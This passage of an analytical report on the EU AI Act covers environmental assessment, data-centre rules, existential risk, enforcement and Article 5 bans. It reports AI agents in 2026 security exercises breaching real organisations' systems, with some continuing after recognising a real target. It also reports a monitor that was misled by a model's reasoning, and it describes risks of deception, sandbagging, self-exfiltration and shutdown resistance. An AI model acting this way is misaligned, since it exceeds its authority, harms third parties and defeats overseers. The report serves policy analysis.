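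This depends on the broad reading of "fundamental rights" discussed earlier, which includes the environment. One objection is that the EU Charter treats environmental protection as a principle for policymakers, not a right that people can claim. Ebert and Herbrich answer that democracy and the rule of law are not Charter rights either, and that the legislators must have known this. They add that on a narrower reading, the Act's promise of a "high level of protection" for the environment would mean almost nothing.

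The definition of a serious incident mentions environmental harm separately, which counts against this view, as explained earlier. The drafting history also counts against it, because Parliament asked for explicit environmental assessments and did not get them. Ebert and Herbrich say that this should not settle the matter, and a court might agree. Until one does, a company that ignores the environment would be taking little legal risk. For the most capable models, the Code mentions environmental damage only as an example of a risk that signatories may consider.

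Ebert and Herbrich propose an assessment in which a developer would compare possible designs by performance and environmental impact. The developer would consider whether a simpler model, or a program without AI, could do the job, and whether to adapt a large existing model or train a small one. If two designs performed about equally well, the developer would have to choose the one with less environmental impact.

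Suppose the company with the exam-marking tool is choosing between an ordinary language model and a reasoning model, and finds that they mark equally well. If marking an essay takes 0.24 watt-hours with the ordinary model and 30 times as much with the reasoning model, a million essays a year take 240 kilowatt-hours with the first and 7,200 with the second. Choosing the ordinary model would save about two thirds of the electricity that an average American home uses in a year. The assessment might cost more than that electricity. For a service with a billion queries a day, the same choice would save about 2.5 terawatt-hours a year.

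Ebert and Herbrich want the assessment to cover all AI systems, because a system's carbon footprint has little to do with whether the Act classes it as high-risk. They are right that the two are largely unrelated, but the example suggests a threshold based on energy use, which would exempt the exam marker and cover the search engine. Either version would require an amendment, because Articles 9 and 55 do not cover ordinary systems under any interpretation of "fundamental rights".

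### How other countries compare

The EU's rules have gaps, but they require more of AI developers than any other government's rules do. In their March 2026 comparison of eleven jurisdictions, Ebert and colleagues found that only the EU has binding rules on disclosing the energy use of individual AI models. Where other governments regulate AI's energy use, their rules apply to buildings.

| | Rules for data centres | Energy disclosure for AI models |
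| --- | --- | --- |
| EU | Compulsory reporting, few binding targets | Compulsory, mainly for training, to authorities only |
| United States | No federal efficiency requirements; some state rules | None |
| China | Compulsory efficiency standards, little transparency | None |
| Japan | Compulsory reporting for large energy users; an efficiency target for 2030 | None |

Singapore, Brazil and the United Arab Emirates combine general energy duties with voluntary guidance, much as Japan does. Britain and Canada are closer to the American approach. No jurisdiction in the comparison requires companies to publish how much energy their models use to answer queries. Ebert and colleagues worry that providers will put their computers where the rules are weakest and serve the whole world from there.

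They want the EU to require published figures for each model, including the number of queries and the regions where the computing takes place, along with an energy score like the ones on refrigerators. They also propose giving users the right to switch off generative AI they do not need, for example in web search.

Companies may object that such figures would expose trade secrets. Ebert and colleagues reply that energy use depends on so many hidden factors, from the chips to the way a company groups its queries, that a rival could not infer the design from it. This is convincing for energy per query, which Google and Mistral AI have already published in some form, but less so for the number of queries, from which competitors could learn how a product is selling. A yearly total for each product would reveal less but be harder for outsiders to check.

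### What data centres must report

The EU's Energy Efficiency Directive of 2023 instead places its duties on the operators of data centres. It applies to every data centre in the EU whose computing equipment has a power demand of at least 500 kilowatts, whether or not it runs AI. According to Ebert and Herbrich, operators must report energy consumption, water use, waste heat, renewable energy and several other indicators each year. The data go into an EU database, and the Commission publishes aggregate results.

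Two of the main indicators are ratios. Power usage effectiveness (PUE) is a data centre's total energy use divided by the energy that reaches its computing equipment. The EU average was 1.6 in 2023, so for every 100 kilowatt-hours that reached computing equipment, the average centre used another 60 for cooling and other overheads. Water usage effectiveness is the amount of water a centre takes in divided by the energy its computing equipment uses.

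The directive also requires companies that use more than 10 terajoules of energy a year (about 2.8 gigawatt-hours) to have regular energy audits, and those that use more than 85 terajoules to run an energy management system. But it does not set a minimum efficiency for data centres. Germany's 2023 law goes further. It sets PUE limits of 1.2 to 1.5, depending on a centre's age, and requires centres to run entirely on renewable electricity from January 2027. German operators must also tell each customer every year how much energy that customer was responsible for, which would help a company that trains a model on rented computers fill in the Code's form.

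In 2026 the Commission proposed an EU-wide rating scheme that sorts data centres into classes by energy and water efficiency and gives each centre an electronic label. It planned to adopt the scheme in the second quarter of that year, according to *AI energy consumption and data centre rating under spotlight* (Jones, 2026). The scheme is meant to help buyers compare data centres and does not by itself require inefficient ones to improve.

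### Is energy law the better tool?

REVOLVE's *Energy Costs Remain Out of Sight in the AI Act* describes a disagreement over whether the Act should regulate energy use. One camp fears an unsustainable boom if the Act contains no binding limits on energy and emissions. The other sees the Act as a general law on AI and would leave energy to separate laws.

The second camp is largely right about limits. A kilowatt-hour does the same damage whether it is used to train a chatbot or stream a film, and a cap on AI alone would favour other wasteful uses. Data centre operators also have the meters to measure electricity use. The EU's Emissions Trading System already caps total emissions from its power stations, so a new data centre in Ireland should mainly raise the price of emission permits rather than total emissions. Similarly, a carbon price or a limit on drilling works however a company found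 its oil, while an AI developer could only guess at what its customer might discover. Even Ebert and Herbrich's boldest ideas, such as tradable energy budgets for AI or a duty on AI companies to build new renewable supply, are energy policy.

Energy law is weaker at providing information. Power usage effectiveness (PUE) measures how efficiently a building delivers power to its computers, not what they do with it. One data centre might answer a million questions with a small model while another uses the same electricity to answer 30,000 with a reasoning model, and the two could report identical figures. Those figures would not help a school or a retailer choose between models.

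European energy law also doesn't apply outside the EU. If a company trains its model in Texas and answers European queries from there, neither the directive nor the emissions cap applies, but the AI Act does, because the company offers the model in the EU. A duty to publish energy per query would therefore fit better in the AI Act than in any data-centre law. It would work best for services such as ChatGPT, where one company runs the model and counts the queries. Once thousands of people have downloaded an open model, nobody knows how often they use it, and the energy it uses is recorded only as part of their overall electricity consumption.

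## Does the Act cover existential risk?

An existential risk is a risk that humanity will go extinct or permanently lose its ability to shape its future. The AI Act never uses the term, but it addresses some events that could lead to such a disaster, mainly through its rules on systemic risk for the most capable models. Whether the Act covers a particular existential risk therefore depends on how the disaster would come about.

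Recital 110 comes closest to covering existential risk. It lists risks that international approaches have identified, including "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent", which means that a model might pursue something other than what people want from it. It also mentions models that copy themselves or train other models. These are central worries for people who think AI could cause human extinction, but the largest disaster the recital describes is a chain reaction that affects "up to an entire city, an entire domain activity or an entire community".

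That phrase sets no legal limit, because the recital's list is open-ended. Human extinction would also easily meet the requirement of a "significant impact on the Union market". A company would therefore struggle to argue that the Act excludes a risk because it is too large.

### Losing control of a model

The safety chapter of the *Code of Practice* (2025) defines loss of control as the risk of "humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". Possible causes include deception, self-improvement, power-seeking and resistance to people changing the model's goals.

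The Code covers some fairly exotic possibilities. Its definition of deception includes a model recognising a test and deliberately performing badly. Its definition of insider threats includes AI models, so companies that sign the Code have to consider whether a model could steal its own weights. They would have to report such a theft to the AI Office within five days of finding out. They must also estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest risk tier any of their models has reached, which should give the AI Office some warning.

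These duties work best when one company's model causes the disaster and the company can test for it in advance.

| Possible route to catastrophe | What the Act and the Code do |
| --- | --- |
| A released model deceives its developer, copies itself or resists shutdown | Signatories must always assess this |
| A leading general-purpose model helps someone make a pandemic virus | Signatories must always assess this |
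| A specialised biology model does the same | Probably nothing, because it is probably not a general-purpose model |
| A company loses control of a model that it uses only in its own laboratory | Lawyers disagree about whether the duties apply |
| A purely military system escalates a war | Nothing |
| Agents from several companies set each other off | Each company considers interactions when it assesses its own model |
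| People hand over decisions until they can no longer take them back | Very little |

### Losing influence while every model obeys

Suppose a country's pension agency lets AI agents decide a tenth of its cases in 2028 and adds another tenth every year. The agents are cheaper than officials and make fewer mistakes. By 2037 they decide every case, the officials who knew the rules have retired, and nobody can do the work by hand. The minister can still order the agency to switch the agents off, but millions of people would then stop receiving their pensions.

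If the courts, the tax office, the newspapers and most companies have done the same, people may keep all their formal powers but be unable to use them. Governments have always had to take some account of what people want, because they need them as workers, taxpayers and soldiers. That need weakens as AI takes over this work. Humanity could in principle lose most of its influence this way even if no model ever disobeyed an instruction.

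The Code's definition of loss of control wouldn't cover this dependence because it concerns people's ability to control a model. The company behind the pension agency's model could show that it follows instructions and shuts down when told to. The dependence comes from thousands of separate decisions by the company's customers. The company might consider it as a risk to democratic processes or to society as a whole, but the Code doesn't require the company to run any tests.

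The Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems, which under Annex III include those used for decisions on public benefits. This would help a little, but an official who confirms 500 decisions a day will probably not stay good at making them.

Societies already depend on electricity and computers and have not lost control of their future. Voters could also notice growing dependence on AI and demand that agencies keep enough trained staff. But AI, unlike a power station, can be used to decide who gets a pension, and each step towards dependence may look sensible when the agency takes it. In any case, a product-safety law is a poor tool for preventing this dependence. A government that wants to keep the ability to run its own services can do more through its budget and hiring than the AI Office can by testing a model.

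### Harm from many systems at once

The Code's list of possible sources of risk includes models that collude with other models, fail to coordinate with them or come into conflict with them. Signatories consider these sources when they identify risks, but each assesses only its own model.

AI agents that pass all their tests alone could still cause harm together. For example, several companies might sell agents that defend computer networks. When one agent inspects a suspicious server, the agent guarding that server could mistake the inspection for an attack and cut the connection. A third agent could react to the lost connection, and within minutes several hospitals could be offline. To find the problem beforehand, the companies would have had to test their agents together, and ten agents can form 45 pairs and 120 groups of three. The Code encourages companies to share evaluation methods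 but doesn't give them access to each other's unreleased models.

The AI Office receives reports from all the signatories, so it is better placed than any of them to look for such dangers, but it may not have the time. The independent experts who led the drafting of the safety chapter, including Yoshua Bengio and Marietje Schaake, warned in a statement published with the Code that nobody at the AI Office was responsible for following developments in frontier AI. They asked for a foresight unit to do this.

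### Eight billion lives and an unknown probability

The Act defines risk as the combination of the probability of a harm and its severity, which works when somebody can estimate both. Human extinction would be enormously severe, but nobody knows its probability, so the result depends almost entirely on a guess at that probability.

Suppose a company compares two risks from a new model. It estimates a 1% chance that criminals will use the model in an attack on hospitals that kills 500 people, which gives 5 expected deaths. It then asks two experts how likely the model is to escape human control and kill all 8 billion people.

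| | Probability | Deaths | Expected deaths |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Attack on hospitals | 1 in 100 | 500 | 5 |
| Extinction, according to the first expert | 1 in 100,000 | 8 billion | 80,000 |
| Extinction, according to the second expert | 1 in 10 billion | 8 billion | 0.8 |

Extinction is 16,000 times as important as the attack on the first expert's estimate, but less important than the attack on the second's. Both experts might call the probability "very low", and the company has no good way to choose between their estimates. By the same statistical rule as for the exam-marking tool, the company would need about 30 billion tests without a failure to support the second expert's estimate by testing alone, and the tests would have to resemble the real situation closely.

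Taking the multiplication literally can also lead to absurd results. If somebody claims that a spelling checker has a one-in-a-billion chance of causing human extinction, the expected number of deaths is 8, and the spelling checker becomes a higher priority than the attack on hospitals. A regulator has to be able to dismiss possibilities that have no plausible way of happening.

The Code lets companies express risk in words instead of numbers, such as "unlikely" or "high". This avoids false precision but hides the scale of the worst outcomes. If a company's top category of severity starts at 1,000 deaths, human extinction falls into the same category, even though it would kill 8 million times as many people. Extinction is also different in kind, because product-safety law relies on people learning from accidents, and nobody would be alive to do that. The Code does count irreversibility among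 the features that can contribute to a systemic risk. It also gives companies only two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, though a reporting deadline would not help after extinction.

The Code's risk tiers are a better answer, because a company can check whether a model is able to copy itself to another computer and keep running there, and it doesn't have to estimate the chance of human extinction first. The Code also refers to the precautionary principle, the idea that a lack of scientific certainty is not a reason to ignore a serious danger. But under the Code, this principle means only that companies should take current trends into account when they identify risks. Each company still decides how much capability is too much.

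### The incidents of 2026

Until recently, most evidence about loss of control came from experiments and theory. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that an AI agent running on two of its models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Experts saw the break-in as an example of both loss of control and AI-enabled cyberattack, according to *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026).

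Anthropic then searched its own records and reported three similar cases in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). By September it had found a fourth. In all four, Claude models entered the systems of real organisations during security exercises. The models were told they had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected them. They were also running without the safeguards that Anthropic adds to its released products.

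Anthropic at first described the incidents as closer to operational failures. In September it concluded that the models had interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing, and had been willing to risk harm to complete their task. One model stopped once it realised that its target was real. Another recognised that its target was a real company but attacked it, assuming that the exercise allowed this. In a simulated version of one exercise, the worst-behaved model took a severely harmful action in about 80% of runs, and two newer models did so in about 30%.

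The configuration mistake can't explain every incident. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that a Claude model took unauthorised actions in a separate test by the UK's AI Security Institute, after the testers had deliberately given it internet access.

These incidents fit only part of the Code's definition of loss of control. Anthropic could shut the models down, and it found no sign that they had hidden their actions, worked together or pursued goals of their own. But it had not reliably directed them, and it did not notice the incidents for some time. The fourth happened in January, and Anthropic found it in August. The Code's five-day reporting deadline starts when a company learns of its model's involvement, so Anthropic would not have had to report that incident before August.

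The assessment also shows how much the EU's rules depend on tests that may not work. Anthropic's pre-release checks gave no warning of misbehaviour this serious. When Anthropic later tried a new monitoring tool on the records, the tool missed the worst incident because it accepted the model's written reasoning that nothing real was at stake.

### METR's review

In its risk report for February to July 2026, Anthropic rated the risk from misaligned models in high-stakes settings as "low". The previous rating was "very low", according to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). METR reviewed the rating in October, in *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Its best guess was that the risk was low, but mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and much less because of Anthropic's safeguards and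 training. METR called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

METR (2026) had made a similar criticism in May, when it found that Anthropic had not adequately supported the claim in an earlier report that the catastrophic risk from AI automating research was very low.

If a model is safe mainly because it is not very capable, the next model may not be safe. The Code partly addresses this. A signatory must explain to the AI Office why a model's risks are acceptable and what foreseeable conditions would make that explanation no longer true. It must normally update its report on its most capable models at least every six months, and a serious incident or near miss can require an earlier update. Anthropic would therefore have to address METR's main point in its reports to the AI Office,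 although the public might never see its response.

### The AI Office's first months

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in August 2026, the month its enforcement powers over general-purpose models began. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* dates them to 29 August. In one set, the AI Office asked about safety, security, outside evaluations and the monitoring of models after release. It did not name the recipients, but they reportedly included developers of some of the most advanced models. It sent the other set to more than 30 companies that had not published proper summaries of their training data.

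On 11 September, asked about the OpenAI incidents, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier told providers to get their advanced models under control. He added that in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models". Cornelißen (2026) notes in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* that the Commission had not previously raised the possibility of a recall over specific incidents.

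These are early steps, since a request for information normally comes before any formal proceedings. But they came within six weeks of the start of enforcement, and the safety requests covered monitoring and external testing, which the incidents had made urgent.

### A real but partial safeguard

Defenders of the EU's rules can point out that few other governments have anything comparable. A company that signs the Code must justify to the AI Office its decision to go ahead with a model, including details that it keeps from the public. The experts who led the drafting of the Code's safety chapter called it "the best framework of its kind in the world", though they were judging their own work. Most of the leading American developers have signed at least that chapter, so the rules already influence how companies handle their strongest models.

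The rules can be worthwhile even if they do not prevent every catastrophe. They may reduce the chance of an irreversible disaster if they make a company run one more test or fix a monitoring tool before a release. They also let one public authority see what several competing companies are doing.

The main weakness of this defence is geographical. The Commission's strongest power is to take a model off the EU market. This gives it leverage over companies that want European customers, but a model that escaped from a data centre in Texas could harm Europeans even if nobody had sold it in Europe. The Commission's page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* also does not list large Chinese developers such as DeepSeek and Alibaba among the signatories. Like Meta, they must still follow the Act when they offer models in the EU, but the AI Office cannot hold them to the Code's specific commitments.

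### Companies choose how much risk to accept

Other critics think the rules are much too weak for a risk of this size, because companies decide for themselves how much risk is acceptable. Suppose two companies test whether their models can copy themselves to another computer. One requires new safeguards once a model succeeds in 20% of attempts, and the other requires them only at 60%. A model that succeeds 40% of the time would need new safeguards at the first company but not at the second. Both companies could be following the Code if they can justify their limits to the AI Office.

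Companies can also change their limits. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, by the writer Zvi Mowshowitz, describes Anthropic's current safety policy as "a plan of action, not a set of commitments". The previous version committed the company to slow down or stop if it could not show that the risks were under control. In an exchange reproduced in Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, the safety advocate Nathan Calvin objects that Anthropic abandoned this commitment, and that the separate framework it wrote to comply with regulation places no binding limits on its internal use of models. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, defends both documents as necessary for flexibility.

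The Act does not require a licence to train or release a model. A company has to notify the Commission about a model above the compute threshold, but, unlike a company selling a new medicine, it does not have to wait for approval. It normally sends the AI Office its risk report by the day of release. If the AI Office considers the company to be acting in good faith, the company can send a shorter interim report and deliver the full one up to 15 working days later, when millions of people could already be using the model.

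The AI Office also has few people to read these reports. Its evaluation unit had 36 staff in July 2026 (Stan 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). The experts behind the safety chapter had wanted 100 in the AI safety unit. Trade politics may also make the Commission cautious. Soares reports that Donald Trump accused the EU of robbing American companies after it announced an €890 million fine for Google under the Digital Markets Act.

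The best reply to the case for licensing is that an authority needs to know how to tell whether a model is safe before it can issue licences. METR's review suggests that even specialists cannot yet rule out misalignment with confidence. The authority would therefore have to approve models on inadequate evidence or refuse all the most advanced ones. Some supporters of licensing would welcome that refusal, but they are then arguing for a prohibition, which needs its own justification.

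The reply is weaker for the limits on acceptable risk. The AI Office could publish minimum standards, such as a success rate at self-copying at which a model always needs stronger safeguards, without licensing anyone. It would sometimes set them wrongly, but so will the companies, which have billions of euros at stake. The AI Office can already challenge a company's justification, and whether it does so in its first cases will matter a great deal. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, one of the organisations that urged the Commission to use its powers early, told Soares that the first three to six months were likely to set the tone for years.

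### Does extinction crowd out present harms?

Other critics think the EU pays too much attention to extreme risks. They point out that algorithms already reject job applicants unfairly and people use AI to make fake nude pictures of women they know, whereas no AI has come close to ending humanity. They argue that regulators' staff and politicians' patience are limited, so time spent on a speculative disaster leaves less time for people who need help now. Talk of extinction can also flatter AI companies by making their products sound immensely powerful.

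The current timetable seems to support this complaint. Providers of the most capable models already have to manage the risk of loss of control, but the Act does not require makers of hiring tools to check for bias until December 2027. Discrimination is also no longer among the risks that the Code always requires companies to assess, though loss of control still is.

But the high-risk rules are late mainly because the technical standards and national authorities were not ready, and nobody has shown that work on extreme risks caused the delay. The EU has also acted quickly on some present harms. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) points to the new ban on AI that generates non-consensual sexual images, and to the Commission's investigation of X in January over similar images made with its Grok tool. In its first requests, the AI Office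 asked about copyright as well as safety.

The two kinds of risk also share some causes. Several organisations have already had to deal with Claude models in their systems, and people don't have to believe that AI could cause human extinction to want AI companies to test their agents better. David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, resigned in autumn 2026 because he thought AI companies were not being nearly careful enough. Mowshowitz notes in *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken* that Robinson was not especially worried about existential risk.

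Tests for loss of control and tests for discrimination still compete to some extent for evaluators' time. An evaluator who spends a month testing whether a model can copy itself cannot spend that month testing whether it gives worse medical advice to women. The complaint is strongest about the Code's list of compulsory risks, which was a direct choice about what companies must examine. Restoring discrimination to that list would not require dropping loss of control, and companies already have much of the data they would need to test for discrimination.

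## Which AI practices does the Act ban, and on what grounds?

The Act lets a company sell a risky hiring tool or release a powerful model if it manages the risks, but with one partial exception, testing cannot make a practice banned by Article 5 legal. The article originally contained eight bans, in force since February 2025, and the AI Omnibus added two on sexual images that apply from December 2026.

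The Act simply lists the bans by letter, but they reject four different kinds of thing.

| What the ban rejects | Banned practices |
| --- | --- |
| A method | Harmful manipulation; exploiting vulnerable people; scraping faces to build recognition databases |
| A purpose | Social scoring; predicting crime from personality; inferring sensitive traits from biometric data |
| A setting | Emotion recognition at work and in education; live facial recognition by police in public places |
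| An output | Sexual images of real people without their consent; child sexual abuse material |

The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* stresses that the Act bans practices rather than technologies. For example, a hospital may use emotion-recognition software that would be banned in a school. The bans also apply to general-purpose systems such as chatbots.

### Manipulation, exploitation and scraping

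The ban on manipulation covers AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. It applies only if these techniques seriously impair people's ability to make an informed decision, lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and cause significant harm or are reasonably likely to. Distorting people's decisions can be either the system's objective or its effect, so a company cannot escape the ban just by saying that the distortion was unintended.

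Suppose a criminal uses AI to clone a woman's voice, then phones her father in that voice and says she needs €20,000 for an operation. If he pays, the call probably meets every condition of the ban. The European Commission's *Report adopted pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2026) accepts that the ban may cover such scams if the financial harm is significant and plausibly results from the AI. The news assistant that leaves out dull stories would not be banned, because it uses no deliberately manipulative technique.

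A second ban covers AI that exploits people's vulnerability due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. This ban, too, applies only if the AI distorts behaviour and causes significant harm, but the AI doesn't have to use a deceptive technique. An app that identifies users in debt and pushes ruinous loans at them when they are most desperate could break the ban even if everything it tells them is true.

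The two bans differ in how they word the harm required. If a chatbot tricks 10,000 pensioners into paying €20 each, the total loss is €200,000, but no individual loses much. The manipulation ban covers significant harm to a "group of persons", so an authority could add up the losses. That would be harder under the exploitation ban, which refers only to harm to "that person or another person".

The third banned method is building or expanding a facial recognition database by untargeted scraping of images from the internet or CCTV footage. The text has no exceptions, but it covers only "untargeted" scraping, so searching for pictures of one particular person is not banned. Collecting images of faces to train an image generator is also outside the ban, because the result is not a recognition database.

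### Social scoring and other banned purposes

Social scoring means evaluating or classifying people over time by their social behaviour or personal characteristics. The Act bans it only if the score leads to people being treated badly in a context unrelated to the one the data came from, or in a way that is unjustified or disproportionate to their behaviour. A city that cut a family's housing benefit because of unpaid library fines would probably break the ban on both grounds. A bank that refused a loan because the applicant had failed to repay earlier ones would not, although its credit-scoring system would be high-risk. The ban applies to companies as well as public bodies.

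The Act also bans AI that predicts, solely from profiling or personality traits, whether someone will commit a crime. Police may still use AI to support a human assessment that is already based on objective, verifiable facts directly linked to a crime. For example, police cannot use software to label a 19-year-old a likely burglar from his neighbourhood and temperament alone, but detectives can use it to support their assessment if they have found his fingerprints at the scene.

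This ban is narrow. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) exclude predictions about locations, companies and administrative offences from it. The word "solely" may narrow it even more, because a developer could argue that adding one verifiable fact, such as an earlier conviction, makes the system legal. The system would then normally be classed as high-risk.

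The last banned purpose is inferring an individual's race, political opinions, trade union membership, religious or philosophical beliefs, sex life or sexual orientation from biometric data, such as a face or voice. Age and sex are not on the list, so a shop camera that estimates customers' ages does not break this ban. The ban does not cover labelling or filtering lawfully acquired biometric datasets, so a developer can check, for instance, whether a set of photographs includes enough people with dark skin. It also does not cover categorising biometric data in law enforcement.

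### Emotion recognition at work and in schools

This ban would stop the company with the exam-marking tool from selling schools a webcam feature that tells teachers which pupils look bored. A system that detects panic in a pilot's voice could qualify for the exception for medical and safety uses.

The Act defines emotion recognition as inferring emotions from biometric data, so software that guesses an employee's mood from the wording of emails is probably outside the ban. Several groups that answered a 2025 consultation wanted to extend the ban to migration, where the Act classes emotion recognition only as high-risk. The European Commission replied that it had no evidence that the high-risk rules would fail to protect people's rights there, but it could hardly have such evidence because those rules do not apply yet.

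### Live facial recognition by police

The most disputed ban is on "real-time" remote biometric identification, which in practice mostly means cameras that compare the faces of passers-by with a list of wanted people. Parliament's negotiating position of 14 June 2023 (European Sources Online) would have banned this in publicly accessible places for everyone, including the police, and allowed searches of recorded footage only for serious crimes and with a judge's permission. The member states wanted to keep the exceptions for live use that the Commission had proposed, and largely succeeded.

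The final ban applies only to law enforcement, and it covers using the technology, not selling it. Data protection law deals with shops and stadiums. Police may use live recognition when it is strictly necessary for one of three purposes:

- a targeted search for victims of abduction, human trafficking or sexual exploitation, or for missing people;
- preventing a specific and imminent threat to life or physical safety, or a genuine threat of a terrorist attack;
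- finding a suspect in one of the crimes listed in Annex II, such as murder, rape or armed robbery, if the crime carries a maximum sentence of at least four years.

Police also need a national law that permits the use, and each country may allow all, some or none of the exceptions. The police force must assess the effect on fundamental rights and register the system in the EU database, and a court or independent authority must authorise each use.

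Suppose police believe that a man who has abducted a child is heading to a railway station. In an emergency, they can turn on facial recognition cameras there and request authorisation within 24 hours. If the judge refuses, they must stop at once and delete the data and results. They may use the system only to confirm the identity of the person they are looking for, within limits on time and area. They may not make a decision that harms someone legally based on a match alone, so an officer who gets an alert still has to check it. They could not use the cameras to look for pickpockets, because theft is not among the offences listed in Annex II.

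Police forces that support the technology say it finds dangerous people whom officers would miss in a crowd. London's Metropolitan Police, which is outside the EU, regularly uses live facial recognition and reported 962 resulting arrests in the year to September 2025. Its cameras scanned more than three million faces and produced ten false alerts, about one in 300,000. At that rate, a network that scanned a million faces a day would wrongly flag about three people daily. Eight of the ten false alerts in London concerned Black people, although ten cases are too few to show much about the cause.

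Digital-rights groups such as European Digital Rights and Amnesty International wanted the complete ban. They argue that scanning a whole crowd to find one person treats everyone in it as a suspect and may discourage people from protesting. They also fear that once a city has bought the cameras and software to investigate kidnappings, a later government will use them for other purposes. London's low error rate doesn't reduce this risk, because greater accuracy would make the system more useful to a government that wanted a list of protesters.

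In March 2025, Hungary's parliament passed a law that allowed the authorities to ban Pride marches and to identify participants with facial recognition, although attending a banned march was only a petty offence punishable by a fine. Critics said the law broke the AI Act. Whether it did depended partly on whether identification counts as "real-time" if images taken at a march are compared afterwards. The Act treats identification after a short delay as real-time, to prevent evasion, but it does not say how short the delay must be.

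The Act treats searching recorded footage as high-risk rather than banning it. Once the high-risk duties apply, police looking for a particular suspect will generally need authorisation, which they can request up to 48 hours after the search. Critics see this as the biggest gap in the ban, because a protester may fear being identified next week as much as being identified today. Delay matters far more to police chasing a kidnapper, who need to find the person quickly. The final rules therefore protect people from being stopped in the street much better than they protect their anonymity.

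### Grok and the ban on sexual images

The two newest bans came when they did because of Grok, the chatbot built into Elon Musk's social network X. After X introduced picture editing with Grok in late December 2025, users created and shared large numbers of sexualised fake images of women and girls, according to Tech Policy Press' *EU moves to regulate AI nudification but key challenges remain*. Authorities soon opened investigations under the Digital Services Act and data protection law, but none of the AI Act's existing bans covered this use of AI.

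According to the European Commission, fake nudes fall outside the bans on manipulation and exploitation because the bans concern AI that changes how somebody behaves, and a fake nude harms a woman without making her do anything. The Commission found this gap in incidents reported between January 2024 and May 2025, so the problem was visible well before the Grok scandal.

The Commission's November 2025 proposal for the AI Omnibus contained no ban on sexual deepfakes, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. Bertuzzi's *AI companies see sexual-deepfakes ban now added to EU countries’ position* (2026) reports that the member states added one in March 2026 after France, Spain, Germany and Slovakia threatened to block their common position. Parliament also included a ban in its position.

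The first new ban covers AI that generates or manipulates realistic images, video or audio showing an identifiable person's intimate parts, or showing that person in sexually explicit activity, without explicit consent. It doesn't cover cartoons or edits that leave the nudity and sexual content unchanged, such as brightening a photograph. The second ban covers child sexual abuse material, regardless of consent. It exempts people with a lawful reason, such as police investigating a crime or testers checking a system's safeguards.

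A provider breaks either ban if it sells a system intended for such material. It can also break either ban with an ordinary image generator that lacks reasonable safeguards, if users can foreseeably and repeatedly produce the material without significant technical changes. This is the partial exception to the rule that testing cannot make a banned practice legal, because the same generator becomes lawful once its safeguards are reasonable.

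The law sets no acceptable failure rate. If users make a million attempts to undress people with AI and a filter blocks 99.9% of them, 1,000 still succeed. Under the recitals, safeguards are adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent such output or sufficiently reduce its likelihood. The Commission's draft guidelines on the new bans are open for comment until 8 January 2027.

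The final wording also leaves out some of the images that caused the outrage. UA.News reported that the Grok images included a fake picture of Sweden's deputy prime minister, Ebba Busch, in a bikini. The ban does not cover partly nude pictures that reveal no intimate parts and show no sexual activity, so even a humiliating bikini picture would probably be legal under the AI Act.

The exemption for personal use leaves another gap. The Act bans deployers from using AI to make such images, but a man who makes a fake nude of a colleague at home for his own use probably does not breach the ban, though the app's provider might. He could still be breaking national law. A 2024 directive also requires member states to criminalise sharing such images publicly by June 2027.

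Attack of the Fanboy's *The EU is banning nudify apps starting in December* reports two criticisms about proof. The digital-rights advocate Belén Luna Sanz thinks that requiring an identifiable person sets too high a bar for victims. The researcher Silvia Semenzin wants anyone who makes or shares an image to be required to prove consent. The law partly meets Semenzin's demand, since under the recitals, providers of tools designed for intimate images should have a reliable way to collect and demonstrate the consent of the people shown.

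### Dignity and rights, but not jobs or survival

*Prohibited AI Practices under the EU AI Act* (García Majado, 2025) explains that the original bans cover practices that nobody can use without putting fundamental rights and EU values at risk. The European Commission lists the rights that these bans protect, including non-discrimination, privacy, data protection, freedom of expression and assembly, the rights of the child and the presumption of innocence. The values are human dignity, freedom, equality, democracy and the rule of law. For the image bans, the legislators also cited health and safety, because of the lasting psychological harm to victims.

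None of the ten bans is based on harm to the economy or the environment, or on a threat to humanity's survival. The manipulation ban can cover financial loss, but only when someone has distorted a person's decisions. The bans would not cover an AI system because it put a million people out of work or used as much electricity as a small country. A model that could copy itself across the internet and resist shutdown would not be banned either, but would fall under the Act's rules on systemic risk.

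One member state suggested a ban closer to public security, on AI intended to develop or spread malware that could harm critical infrastructure. The European Commission thought other EU laws seemed to cover this danger but agreed to monitor it. In its view, a new ban is justified only if a practice undermines EU values or Charter rights and other EU laws don't already address it. It would be hard to argue that causing mass unemployment meets the first condition, because the Charter does not guarantee anyone a job.

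### Do the bans stop real products?

The bans took effect before anyone could fully enforce them. The Future of Privacy Forum dates enforcement to 2 August 2025, when the Act's penalties began to apply and countries were supposed to have named their authorities. The Commission gives 2 August 2026, when the Act's rules on market surveillance took effect. In early 2026, a year after the original bans began, no authority had announced any action under them. Responsibility is also split among regulators. Ireland, for example, planned to make its central bank responsible for the bans in financial services, its workplace regulator for emotion recognition at work, and its media and data protection regulators for parts of the rest.

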